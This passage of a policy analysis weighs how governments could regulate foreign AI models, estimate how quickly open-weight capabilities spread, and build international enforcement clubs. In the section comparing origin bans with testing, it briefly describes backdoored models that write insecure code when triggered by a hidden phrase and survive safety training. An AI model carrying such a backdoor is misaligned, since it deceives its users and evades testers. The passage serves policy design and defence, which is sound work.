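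Chips do pass through customs, and China has restricted foreign ones less formally. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. In January 2026 it reported that customs officers had told agents that H200 chips were not permitted, and two weeks later that the government had approved purchases by several large companies. Informal guidance lets officials favour domestic manufacturers while still admitting foreign chips when developers badly need them. But because the rules are unpublished, buyers cannot appeal against them or foreign sellers find out how to comply.

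### When a home business alters foreign weights

Import restrictions are hardest to apply when a business downloads a foreign open-weight model, trains it further and sells the result. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, did this with DeepSeek's R1. It retrained the model to answer political questions that the original avoided, published the new weights as R1 1776 and ran the model on servers outside China.

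R1 1776 had an American developer and American hosting, but nearly all of its abilities came from training in China. It would probably count as a product "developed using DeepSeek implementations", so a civilian agency would have to remove it. Conversely, DeepSeek published versions of Meta's Llama that it had trained on R1's answers, which gave a largely American model some of the Chinese model's reasoning patterns. A law that bans "Chinese models" has to specify which of these it covers.

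The 2025 car rule dealt with a similar problem in ordinary software. It exempts open-source code unless a company has modified it for proprietary purposes and not shared the result. A similar rule for AI would exempt free downloads but cover a company that modifies a model and sells it without sharing the changes. Inspectors could locate the seller easily, but the unmodified model may be just as dangerous.

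Under the running rule, the business should have to show that the original model has passed the tests, since it is the only company in the supply chain that the government can enforce the rule against. Few small businesses could pay for those tests. But a regulator can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's help. The US government's AI testing centre evaluated several DeepSeek models in 2025. If a test cost $5 million, for example, and 500 businesses wanted to use the model, a fee of $10,000 each would pay for it. Any business could then look up the result.

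The regulator must also decide which alterations need a new test. European Commission guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. That threshold would be a bad trigger for the running rule, because removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation. But if the original passed its tests with its safeguards removed, a business that removes them later creates no danger that the testers missed. A new test is then needed only if the alteration adds relevant abilities, for example through training on virology data or through tools that let the model attack other computers.

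### Origin or conduct

A legislator can ban models from a named country or ban untested models whatever their origin.

| | "No models from country X" | "No untested models" |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Misses dangerous models from anywhere else | Misses dangers that the tests do not look for |
| Proof | Ownership, training history and the origin of every earlier model it builds on | A test result, and evidence that the model on sale is the one the testers examined |
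| Cost to users | They lose harmless models from X as well | They pay for testing and wait for results |
| Fairness | A developer in X cannot comply by making its model safer | Every developer faces the same standard, though small ones find it more expensive |

In an invented example, developers offer 100 frontier models in a country in one year, 40 of them from Country X. Ten of the 100 are dangerous, including four from X. A ban on X's models removes those four and 36 harmless ones. Another rule tests all 100 models and bars those that fail. If the tests catch 80% of the dangerous models, this rule removes eight of them, along with three harmless models that fail by mistake.

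The ban by origin would remove more of the dangerous models than testing would only if X made over 80% of them. In general, X's share of the dangerous models has to exceed the share that tests catch. An origin-based rule therefore makes more sense for dangers that tests usually miss, such as backdoors. A developer could build a model that behaves normally until a particular phrase makes it write insecure code. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that such behaviour can survive ordinary safety training, and a tester who does not know the phrase may never find it. If tests catch only 5% of backdoors and a hostile government is the likeliest source, a defence ministry has good reason to refuse that country's models. The argument is much weaker for low-stakes uses, such as a bakery's ordering system.

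Banning models by country of origin is also more disruptive when more people already use them. Most new adaptations of open-weight models now start from Chinese ones, so if Chinese models were banned, the developers of those adaptations would have to rebuild them on other models.

In March 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for many federal agencies, proposed restricting AI by national origin. Its draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to "use only American AI Systems" and prohibited AI components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled. This could have excluded an American model that used a software library written in Toronto. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that GSA dropped the prohibition in June after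 criticism from industry.

The final clause took effect on 19 October. Contractors must still use American-run systems as far as they can, but they must also disclose whether anyone has modified a model to satisfy a foreign government, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. This disclosure is a better test of foreign influence than where the developer is based, although a contractor may not know whether a model has been modified. Contractors can hardly negotiate terms with a developer whose model they downloaded for free, and PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, had called the duties that an earlier draft passed down to open-weight developers unworkable.

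GSA partly accepted this. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that subcontractors now have duties only if they handle government data. Contractors need not pass the foreign-control requirements down to models whose weights, code and training data are all public, but models with only public weights are not exempt. The distinction makes sense if outsiders actually examine the training data for signs of tampering, which would be a huge job for a frontier model.

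The conduct-based version should be the default for the running rule. The government could add a narrow ban based on origin for military, intelligence and other systems where a hidden backdoor would do exceptional damage.

### What an inspector would need

Suppose an inspector visits a company that sells a customer-service program built on foreign weights. To enforce the running rule, the inspector needs:

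- the name and exact version of the original model, with its hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the weights;
- the download record and licence, which show where the company got it;
- records of any further training, including the data, the amount of computation and the date;
- the test result for the original model and, if the company added relevant abilities, for the altered one;
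- access to the live program, to compare its answers with those of the tested copy.

The hash is enough to identify the model if the company has not changed it. If the company has changed it, the inspector can compare its weights with those of the original, because light fine-tuning leaves most of them close to their original values. Asking the model to identify itself would prove little. DeepSeek's V3, for example, sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, probably because its training data contained ChatGPT's answers.

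An inspector enforcing a ban on country X's models would need much of the same evidence, and would also need to know who owns the developer, where the training took place, and whether any of the training data came from a model made in X. The last question is especially hard to answer because a distilled copy need not share any of the original's weights, and the company selling the program may not know the answer either.

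A hosted foreign model is harder to inspect under either rule, because the weights stay abroad and the provider can replace the model overnight. An inspector can send it the same questions every week and look for changes, but the answers vary even when the model is the same. The law could require the provider to give the regulator a copy of the weights or admit inspectors from a participating country, and could bar the service if the provider refuses.

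Suppliers' written assurances can save time. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) suggests that contractors use them, along with existing audit material, to show that they have checked their subcontractors. But an assurance from a reseller that has never seen the weights proves almost nothing about which model it sells. The rule on running models should put the burden of proof on the seller. If a company cannot show which model it runs, the rule should let the regulator treat that model as untested.

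## How long a denial lasts and how to use the time

Every control described so far delays the spread of a dangerous capability, but none stops it permanently. The value of a delay depends entirely on what defenders can finish before it ends. Legislators therefore need an estimate of the diffusion lag, which is how long a frontier capability takes to become available from a source the rule doesn't cover.

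### Estimating the lag

The simplest way to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to count the months between the release of a new open-weight model and that of the first closed model to score at least as high on a broad test. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used this method to estimate a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The method doesn't allow for error in the scores, although a one-point difference can change the answer by months.

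Allowing for such errors, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

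That definition of catching up is generous, and when Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch estimates that the frontier gains 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, and developers of closed models do not release all their best models. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public and private tests, suggests that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it warns that people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, which may make those models perform worse than they should.

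The lag also depends on which country stays out. According to Epoch AI, US developers have made every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. These figures apply if only China stays outside the running rule. If the United States stays outside, there is no lag, because the capability appears there first.

### The lag for cyberattacks

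A general index is a poor guide to any particular danger. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for cyberattacks separately. According to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI tested GLM-5.2 in two ways. On a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need ten years' experience, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

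AISI considers its results from the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. Those networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be shorter. It also warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jump in ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

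Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched part of that jump by August. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a test that uses real flaws in the Chrome browser, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, ran this comparison. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, place GLM-5.3 further behind, using an index that Epoch built from about fifteen tests.

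Open-weight models also differ from one another. British and American government testers found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on the same kind of task, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But an attacker needs only the best available model, so four months is a safer assumption than seven when planning defences against cyberattacks.

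### Why leaders stay ahead while capabilities spread

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) explains how a capability can spread while the leading developers keep their advantage. Better chips and training methods reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it (the "access effect"). The same improvements let each developer get better performance from its existing budget (the "performance effect").

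Suppose a leading company can use 10²⁶ operations to train a model and a smaller laboratory can use 10²⁴, and that training methods become three times as efficient each year. After four years, efficiency has improved 81-fold. The small laboratory can now do what would take 8.1 × 10²⁵ operations with today's methods, nearly enough to match the leader's current model. But the leader can do what would take 8.1 × 10²⁷, so it is still ahead by a factor of 100, and by more if its computing budget has grown faster than the laboratory's.

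New dangers will therefore tend to appear first at a few large developers, where a government can look for them. Those developers' lead also helps defend against some threats. A stronger model can find the software flaws that an older model would exploit, but it cannot make people immune to a pathogen that an older model helped to design.

### A computing threshold in the 2030s

The access effect wears down any law that uses a fixed number of operations to identify dangerous models. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a task that takes 10²⁶ operations now will take 10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ after t years. It falls to 10²⁵ after

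t = ln(10) ÷ ln(g) years.

| Yearly improvement (g) | Years until 10²⁶ becomes 10²⁵ | Reduction after six years | Operations needed after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 729-fold | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| 6 | 1.3 | About 47,000-fold | 2.1 × 10²¹ |
| 60 | 0.6 | About 47 billion-fold | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ |

The lowest rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a wider set of tests and estimated g at about 6, with a large margin of error.

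The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher's rough analysis of how quickly later developers reproduce a capability that someone else has already reached. This rate should be higher because later developers can learn from the leader's methods and train on its model's answers. A 60-fold yearly rate cannot continue for six years, though, because an ordinary laptop could then train today's frontier model in under an hour.

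Two comparisons from Epoch AI's data show why the estimates differ so much. In December 2024, 21 months after the original GPT-4's release, DeepSeek-V3 outscored it with about a sixth of the computation, which implies a g of at least 2.8. In May 2025, only three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, an updated DeepSeek R1 matched it with about an eighth of the computation. Methods did not improve eightfold in three months, and Anthropic probably used more computation than it needed to reach that score. Estimates of catching up therefore include differences between companies as well as improvements in methods.

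Even at g = 3, a threshold of 10²⁶ set now would miss most of its original targets by 2032. By then, the 757 H100s that the US limit on rented chips allows would need only about five days to reproduce a capability that now takes them more than ten years.

Lowering the threshold to keep up would cover too many models. A threshold of 1.4 × 10²³ operations would cover thousands of harmless models, along with Llama 2-13B, a weak model from 2023 that Epoch estimates Meta trained with 1.6 × 10²³ operations.

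A regulator can still use a computing threshold to identify which developers are likely to reach a new capability first, as long as the threshold rises with the frontier. The law should let the regulator change the threshold every year without new legislation, and the threshold should expire if nobody renews it. For capabilities that have already spread, the regulator has to rely on tests of particular models and on domestic protections.

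### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that governments should plan for AI capabilities to spread. As a capability gets cheaper, preventing its spread requires control over more and more people and computers. She proposed treating the time before it becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer", in which society prepares for almost anyone being able to use it.

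One objection is that defenders are too slow to use a buffer. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, speaking about open models in general, pointed out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Buffers also overlap. If a new dangerous capability appears every four months and preparation takes twelve months, defenders have to prepare for three of them at once.

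Others think the danger when the buffer ends is smaller than AI companies claim. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos's weights had leaked in April 2026. He expected more attacks but no collapse. After a series of serious software flaws in October, he revisited this argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely kept his view, but said he was nervous about it and was not a cyber expert.

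Biology is the hardest case for Toner's proposal. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution. A buffer of a few months would not be enough, so the case for controls that lengthen it is stronger. A control that adds two months also gives defenders two more months to adapt, provided they can still use the model, so controls can support adaptation, which Toner presented as an alternative to nonproliferation. The June order against Anthropic did not meet that condition, because it cut off Britain's testers.

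### The exposed period

The exposed period is the time during which attackers have a capability and defenders are not ready for it:

exposed period = time needed to prepare − diffusion lag − delay added by controls.

All three are in months, and preparation starts when the capability first appears. If the result is negative, defenders finish early and the exposed period is zero.

Suppose a new closed model can find and exploit flaws in common web software. Defenders need 12 months to respond: one to get access to the model, three to find the flaws, two to write and test repairs, and six to install them. Without controls, an open-weight model with the same ability would appear after five months, and controls delay it by one more. The exposed period is therefore 12 − 5 − 1 = 6 months.

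| Change | Preparation | Lag | Added delay | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Defenders get access before the model's release | 11 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Installation takes two months | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Both, but the lag is four months and controls add nothing | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

In this example, speeding up installation achieves as much as a control that adds four more months of delay. Chip controls have probably added some delay, but the evidence does not show how much. A government can, however, measure how quickly its hospitals install updates.

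Six months for installation is realistic. Bitsight, a security ratings company, found in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to repair flaws that the US government had listed as already exploited. But the time needed varies widely between organisations. A cloud company might be ready in five months and have no exposed period, while a small hospital that needs 24 months would be exposed for 18.

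The calculation applies to flaws that attackers have not yet found. Publishing a repair reveals where the flaw was, and attackers can work backwards from it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to do this with repairs that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 of computing each. An attacker could have used them to steal files and passwords from someone who opened a malicious web page. Users are therefore exposed to a published flaw for almost all the time it takes to install the repair.

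### Early access and faster repair

A government can require or pay developers to give defenders access to a cyber-capable model before its general release. Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes this to both more capable models and Mozilla's better techniques for using them, so access alone would have achieved less.

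*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in Anthropic's early-access programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. These discoveries don't fully protect users until somebody repairs the flaws and users install the repairs.

The October flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, tested the whole process. Two security firms found them in August with the help of frontier models, and PHP's volunteer and paid maintainers released a fix on 21 October. In *PHP vulnerabilities*, Lee called this the defenders' most significant victory so far in the age of AI. Large hosting and network companies had received advance warning, and most websites had at most a short interruption.

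But details leaked before the repair was ready. *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October and that a later campaign took control of 24 firewalls in four countries. Cloudflare, which protects websites, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, according to Hindustan Times' *The internet is under attack, and we have very few answers*. Few of these attempts appear to have succeeded, partly because attackers had to adapt the method to each target. Hacktron found that frontier models could do this in hours and that the open models it tested could not, so the diffusion lag was still protecting PHP's users.

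Repair was slowest where nobody was paid to do it. In *Black October*, Sundararajan points out that the first release did not cover older versions of PHP and that volunteers did much of the work. A government could fund the maintainers of widely used free software, require commercial sellers to provide automatic updates for a fixed number of years, and pay small hospitals to replace systems that no longer receive updates. These measures would not protect people from fraud or biological attacks, which don't depend on a flaw in software.

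### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who designs a pathogen with a model's help still has to make it, which often means ordering synthetic DNA. A screening law requires suppliers to compare each order with known dangerous sequences and, if it matches one, to check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. The law works regardless of which model the customer used or where that model's developer is based.

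Voluntary screening of DNA orders has performed badly. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used simple methods to disguise orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent the fragments. The software can be improved, though. In 2025, Microsoft researchers and colleagues showed that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that screening tools missed many of them. After the makers updated the tools, they caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

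A law that requires DNA suppliers to screen orders should therefore include surprise test orders and fines for suppliers that fail them. It should also cover benchtop machines that print DNA in a customer's laboratory. But a national law does not stop someone abroad from ordering DNA from a foreign supplier that never screens, and a disease released there could still spread to the home country. The law also does not cover pathogens that people collect from nature. To guard against these dangers, a country needs early detection, protective equipment and the capacity to make vaccines quickly.

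### Identity checks, incident reports and duties on deployers

Stronger identity checks make stolen passwords and convincing imitations less useful. For example, a bank can require a physical security key for logins and call customers back on a known number before making a large transfer. Google reported in 2019 that a prompt on the user's phone blocked 99% of mass phishing attacks and 90% of targeted ones, and that security keys blocked all the attacks it studied. Those attackers did not have today's AI, but a more persuasive email does not help them copy a physical key. The checks do not stop attackers who use software flaws to get in without logging in, and they can exclude people who lack identity papers or a phone.

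Incident reports help other potential victims prepare faster, though even prompt reports come too late if the first attack is catastrophic. Bitsight's figures offer some support, since flaws outside the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities took a median of 621 days to repair, more than three times as long as those on it. Part of that difference must be because the listed flaws are more serious. For AI, the law should require victims as well as developers to report incidents, since a foreign developer may never do so.

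The law could require deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use AI systems in their work, to limit what an AI agent may do without human approval, keep records of its actions and be able to switch it off. A hospital would have to meet these duties whether its software came from California or Shenzhen, so they would also cover foreign models built into other products. The EU's AI Act has similar duties for high-risk uses, including human oversight and keeping records for at least six months. Because the EU has postponed these duties, nobody yet knows how much harm they prevent. They would mainly reduce accidents and careless use, since a foreign criminal who uses a model to attack the hospital will not obey them.

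## Giving other countries reasons to join or to stop evasion

A criminal who attacks a hospital from abroad can ignore the laws of the hospital's country more easily than those of his own. If his country also required tests before release, developers there could not legally have published the model he uses. But his government would have to pay for the tests, while much of the benefit would go to hospitals in other countries.

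### Why a country may gain by staying out

Suppose ten identical countries are deciding whether to adopt the running rule. Each country's tests cost it 4 units and prevent 10 units of harm, spread evenly over all ten countries. If all ten adopt the rule, each gains 10 − 4 = 6. A country that then drops out pays nothing and still gains 9 from the others' tests. A country that tests alone pays 4 to prevent 1 unit of harm to itself. Each country therefore does better by leaving the testing to the others, even though all ten would be better off if everyone tested.

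Economists call this free-riding. William Nordhaus estimated its effect on climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). In his simplest model, a country that acts alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output multiplied by the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. If that damage is $25, a country with a tenth of world output charges $2.50. Given the actual sizes of the world's economies, the average price would be about 12% of the level best for everyone.

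Free-riding should be less of a problem for AI rules than for carbon prices, because a country that tests models protects its own users first. But a small country that mainly hosts data centres for foreign developers would keep very little of the benefit of testing.

The economist Scott Barrett studied which treaties can last when nobody can force a country to stay. He called a treaty self-enforcing if it is in each member's own interest and in the members' joint interest. Such treaties tend to be small. If one of two members leaves, cooperation ends and the leaver loses, but if one of twenty leaves, the other nineteen keep up most of their effort, so the leaver saves its costs and loses little. In Nordhaus's version with identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable. Barrett also reviewed existing treaties and found that few made countries do much more than they would have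 done anyway. Those few included penalties from outside the treaty's own subject, such as limits on trade.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposed a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of 15 regions. Without a tariff, no region joined. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions outside.

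In his example, the tariff gives the United States a reason to join. With a $25 carbon price and no tariff, the country loses $1.2 billion a year if it joins and gains $7 billion if it stays out while other rich countries act. If it stays out, a 4% tariff costs it $15.6 billion, turning the $7 billion gain into an $8.6 billion loss. If it joins, it gains $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders and ends up $35.5 billion ahead.

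Much of that result depends on assuming that outsiders do not retaliate. In the model, a small tariff also benefits the country that imposes it, so members profit from carrying out their threat. If the United States gained nothing from its own tariffs, the advantage of joining over staying out would fall from $44.1 billion to $7.4 billion.

Stricter requirements make a club more expensive to join without raising the tariff on outsiders. At medium tariffs, the club with a $100 target achieved a lower average carbon price than the one with a $50 target, because so few countries joined. A group that starts by requiring two tests for dangerous capabilities should therefore attract more members than one that requires members to copy the EU's entire AI Act.

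### Two treaties that limit trade with outsiders

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best-known example of a trade threat that worked. Under Article 4, members had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. The article also limited trade in products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-members that obeyed the protocol's limits could be exempted. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and a fund set up in 1990 helped with their costs. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

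Conditions favored the trade ban, though. A few companies made most of the chemicals and were developing substitutes, and the US government expected the country to benefit even if it acted alone. The fund also helped, so it is unclear from the protocol how well the ban would have worked by itself.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has weaker limits. Members may not trade the chemicals on its first two lists with non-members. To export chemicals on the third list, which includes common industrial chemicals such as phosgene, they need only a certificate from the buyer's government stating the intended use. Nearly every country joined, but Egypt, Israel and North Korea stayed out for more than 25 years. Restrictions on a few chemicals could hardly outweigh their military reasons for doing so. Syria joined in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after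 a nerve-gas attack, but international investigators later found that its air force had used chemical weapons again. A country that joins under pressure may still break the rule.

### What carries over to AI

Advanced chips resemble the ozone chemicals in that they are physical goods made by few companies, but they have no harmless substitutes that would make them easy for a country to give up. AI models are unlike the ozone chemicals because a country cut off from trade can still download published weights.

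Restrictions on goods made with AI would also be hard to enforce. The Montreal Protocol's members considered banning products made with ozone-depleting chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A product designed with an untested AI model, such as a chair, is at least as hard to recognise. Nordhaus's uniform tariff avoids the problem because customs officers need to know only which country a product comes from.

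AI also differs from carbon in how much each member contributes. A country that joins a climate club lowers total emissions by cutting its own, but 150 countries without a frontier developer can adopt the running rule and still be exposed to a single model published elsewhere. The countries that matter most are few, which eases the problem Barrett identified with large groups. But they include the world's two largest economies, which are best able to withstand a penalty or retaliate against it.

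### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country had adopted minimum standards and could enforce them. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to them. Civil aviation already works partly this way. If a country does not meet international safety standards, the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar its airlines from operating in the United States.

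The proposal's most original part is to make these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Governments usually need political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, but here they would need it to keep trading with that country. Trager and colleagues admit that such an agreement is harder to start. If a key market left, others might follow, and the group might fall back to voluntary enforcement or collapse.

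Certifying countries has the same drawback as banning models by origin, because a careful developer in an uncertified country could not sell even a tested model to members. The Montreal Protocol's exemption suggests letting that developer sell to members if it has its model tested in a participating country. The developer's government would then have less reason to join, but the main purpose of the running rule is to get models tested.

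Governments might also fear that foreign inspectors would steal their companies' secrets. Trager and colleagues reply that national regulators would inspect developers in their own countries, while the international body would check the regulators. The body could inspect companies itself in countries that cannot afford a regulator. This would help a country such as Kenya join, but it would not reassure the US government about how strictly the Chinese government inspects Chinese developers.

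The proposal's ban on imports is its weakest part. As written, it would cover any AI used in developing a product, so a shirt might be barred because its designer had used an uncertified chatbot. A narrower ban on hosted models, published weights and devices that contain them would not cover the shirt, but inspectors could test what it did cover. The suggested licensing threshold of 10²⁴ operations is also out of date, though Trager and colleagues said it would need to change.

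### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes using access to hardware as an incentive. The United States and its allies would form a group whose members commit to regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise gain little, and keep high-risk systems out of the hands of non-members. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software. The shared benefits, such as subsidised access to models or computing power, would compensate countries for the cost of the other commitments.

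O'Keefe himself lists several objections. Chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, the material that nuclear treaties control. Governments might be lenient with their own leading companies, and nobody knows whether inspectors can verify compliance at an acceptable cost. Ansari found that the hardware features most needed to verify a treaty are also the least developed, which strengthens the last objection.

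A country might also accept chips and model weights from the group and then leave with them. Sharing hosted access instead would reduce this risk because the provider can cut it off. But the US order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed allies how suddenly they could lose such access. O'Keefe had suggested that allies might want procedures to restrain the most powerful members. After June, allies would have good reason to insist on such procedures before giving up their own alternatives.

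His plan also depends on China needing American chips. If Huawei can supply frontier developers by the early 2030s, expulsion will threaten China and its customers much less, though it would still hurt countries that rely on Nvidia.

### A coalition of middle powers

Countries with little frontier development could also start an agreement without the United States or China. Trager and colleagues suggest beginning with a small group if a wider agreement proves too difficult. Some middle powers have strong positions in the chip industry. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Japan, South Korea, Germany and Britain supply other important parts or designs.

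Such a coalition could try to withhold these products until the major powers adopted the running rule. The threat would be hard to believe, because ASML's machines rely on American parts and most of these countries rely on the United States for defence. The coalition would do better to pressure developers. In the earlier calculation, ten small markets that accept one another's tests can keep a developer that would have left if each had required its own.

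The members would first have to agree on which models to test. Schwab and colleagues found that of the seventeen governments in their sample that define general-purpose AI, fifteen use a written description or the kind of content it produces. Only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself together with a numerical threshold. South Korea's law could therefore cover a model that Singapore's does not. The coalition could publish a common list of models to test without changing the wording of national laws.

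### The choice to join, in numbers

A country gains by joining if

avoided trade penalties + access benefits > compliance costs.

In this invented example, the group charges a 5% penalty on imports from outsiders. Membership benefits, such as easier access to chips, are worth 4, and complying costs 8. For simplicity, the exporting country bears the whole penalty.

| Case | Exports to the group | Avoided penalty | Access benefits | Compliance costs | Gain from joining |
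|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large exporter | 100 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Small exporter | 40 | 2 | 4 | 8 | −2 |
| Small exporter, penalty of 12% | 40 | 4.8 | 4 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Small exporter, more chips for members | 40 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Small exporter, shared testing | 40 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Small exporter, after its biggest customer joins | 90 | 4.5 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The large exporter joins (9 against 8) and the small one stays out (6 against 8). With the original penalty, the break-even point is exports of 80. The last row shows that the order of recruitment matters, because when a large market joins, its suppliers face the penalty on more of their trade and some of them join too. If that market leaves, they face the penalty on less of their trade and some of them leave too, as Trager and colleagues feared.

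The large exporter also has to believe the threat. If it thinks the group will impose the penalty with probability p, joining is worthwhile only if 5p + 4 > 8, so p must be above 80%. Writing the penalty into members' laws beforehand would make the threat more believable.

Penalties also cost the group money. Suppose the penalty on the small exporter costs buyers in the group 1 unit a year in higher prices, and retaliation costs the group's exporters 3. The group then loses 4 a year, and the country still stays out. If the group could open its testing laboratory to that country for 1.5 a year, the country would join and the group would save 2.5. A penalty is better value against the large exporter, because the threat would be enough and the group would not have to impose it.

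An offer to one country may lead others to demand the same. If five large exporters that would have joined anyway also ask for free testing, the group pays another 7.5. Eligibility should therefore depend on published criteria. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes lower penalties and later deadlines for developing countries with low emissions, but not for the largest emitters. An AI group could likewise give extra time to countries with no frontier developers and few large data centres.

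### Countries that chips pass through

A transit country can help enforce a national AI rule without adopting it, by stopping goods and computing power from reaching those the rule targets. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of its chip controls. It would consider measures against them including import restrictions, new chip licence requirements and a lower status in the US export-control system. The people and companies involved could face Entity List designations and temporary export bans.

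Import restrictions could hurt industries unrelated to chips, and it is uncertain whether trade law permits them. BIS also offered the five named countries an incentive to cooperate. When it reviews licences for them, it will consider how effective their export controls are and how well they coordinate with BIS on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*.

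Within days, Malaysia promised to cooperate. Its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on 25 November, "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The government pledged to tell data centres not to host, lease space to or serve companies that the United States had blacklisted. Its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

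Compliance may cost Malaysia fairly little. Amir said that Western companies dominate its largest data centres, and American companies are exempt from the new country-wide licence requirement. In the worst case modelled by the bank CIMB, the US rule would cut Malaysia's 2027 economic growth by 0.19 percentage points. The economy grew 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026.

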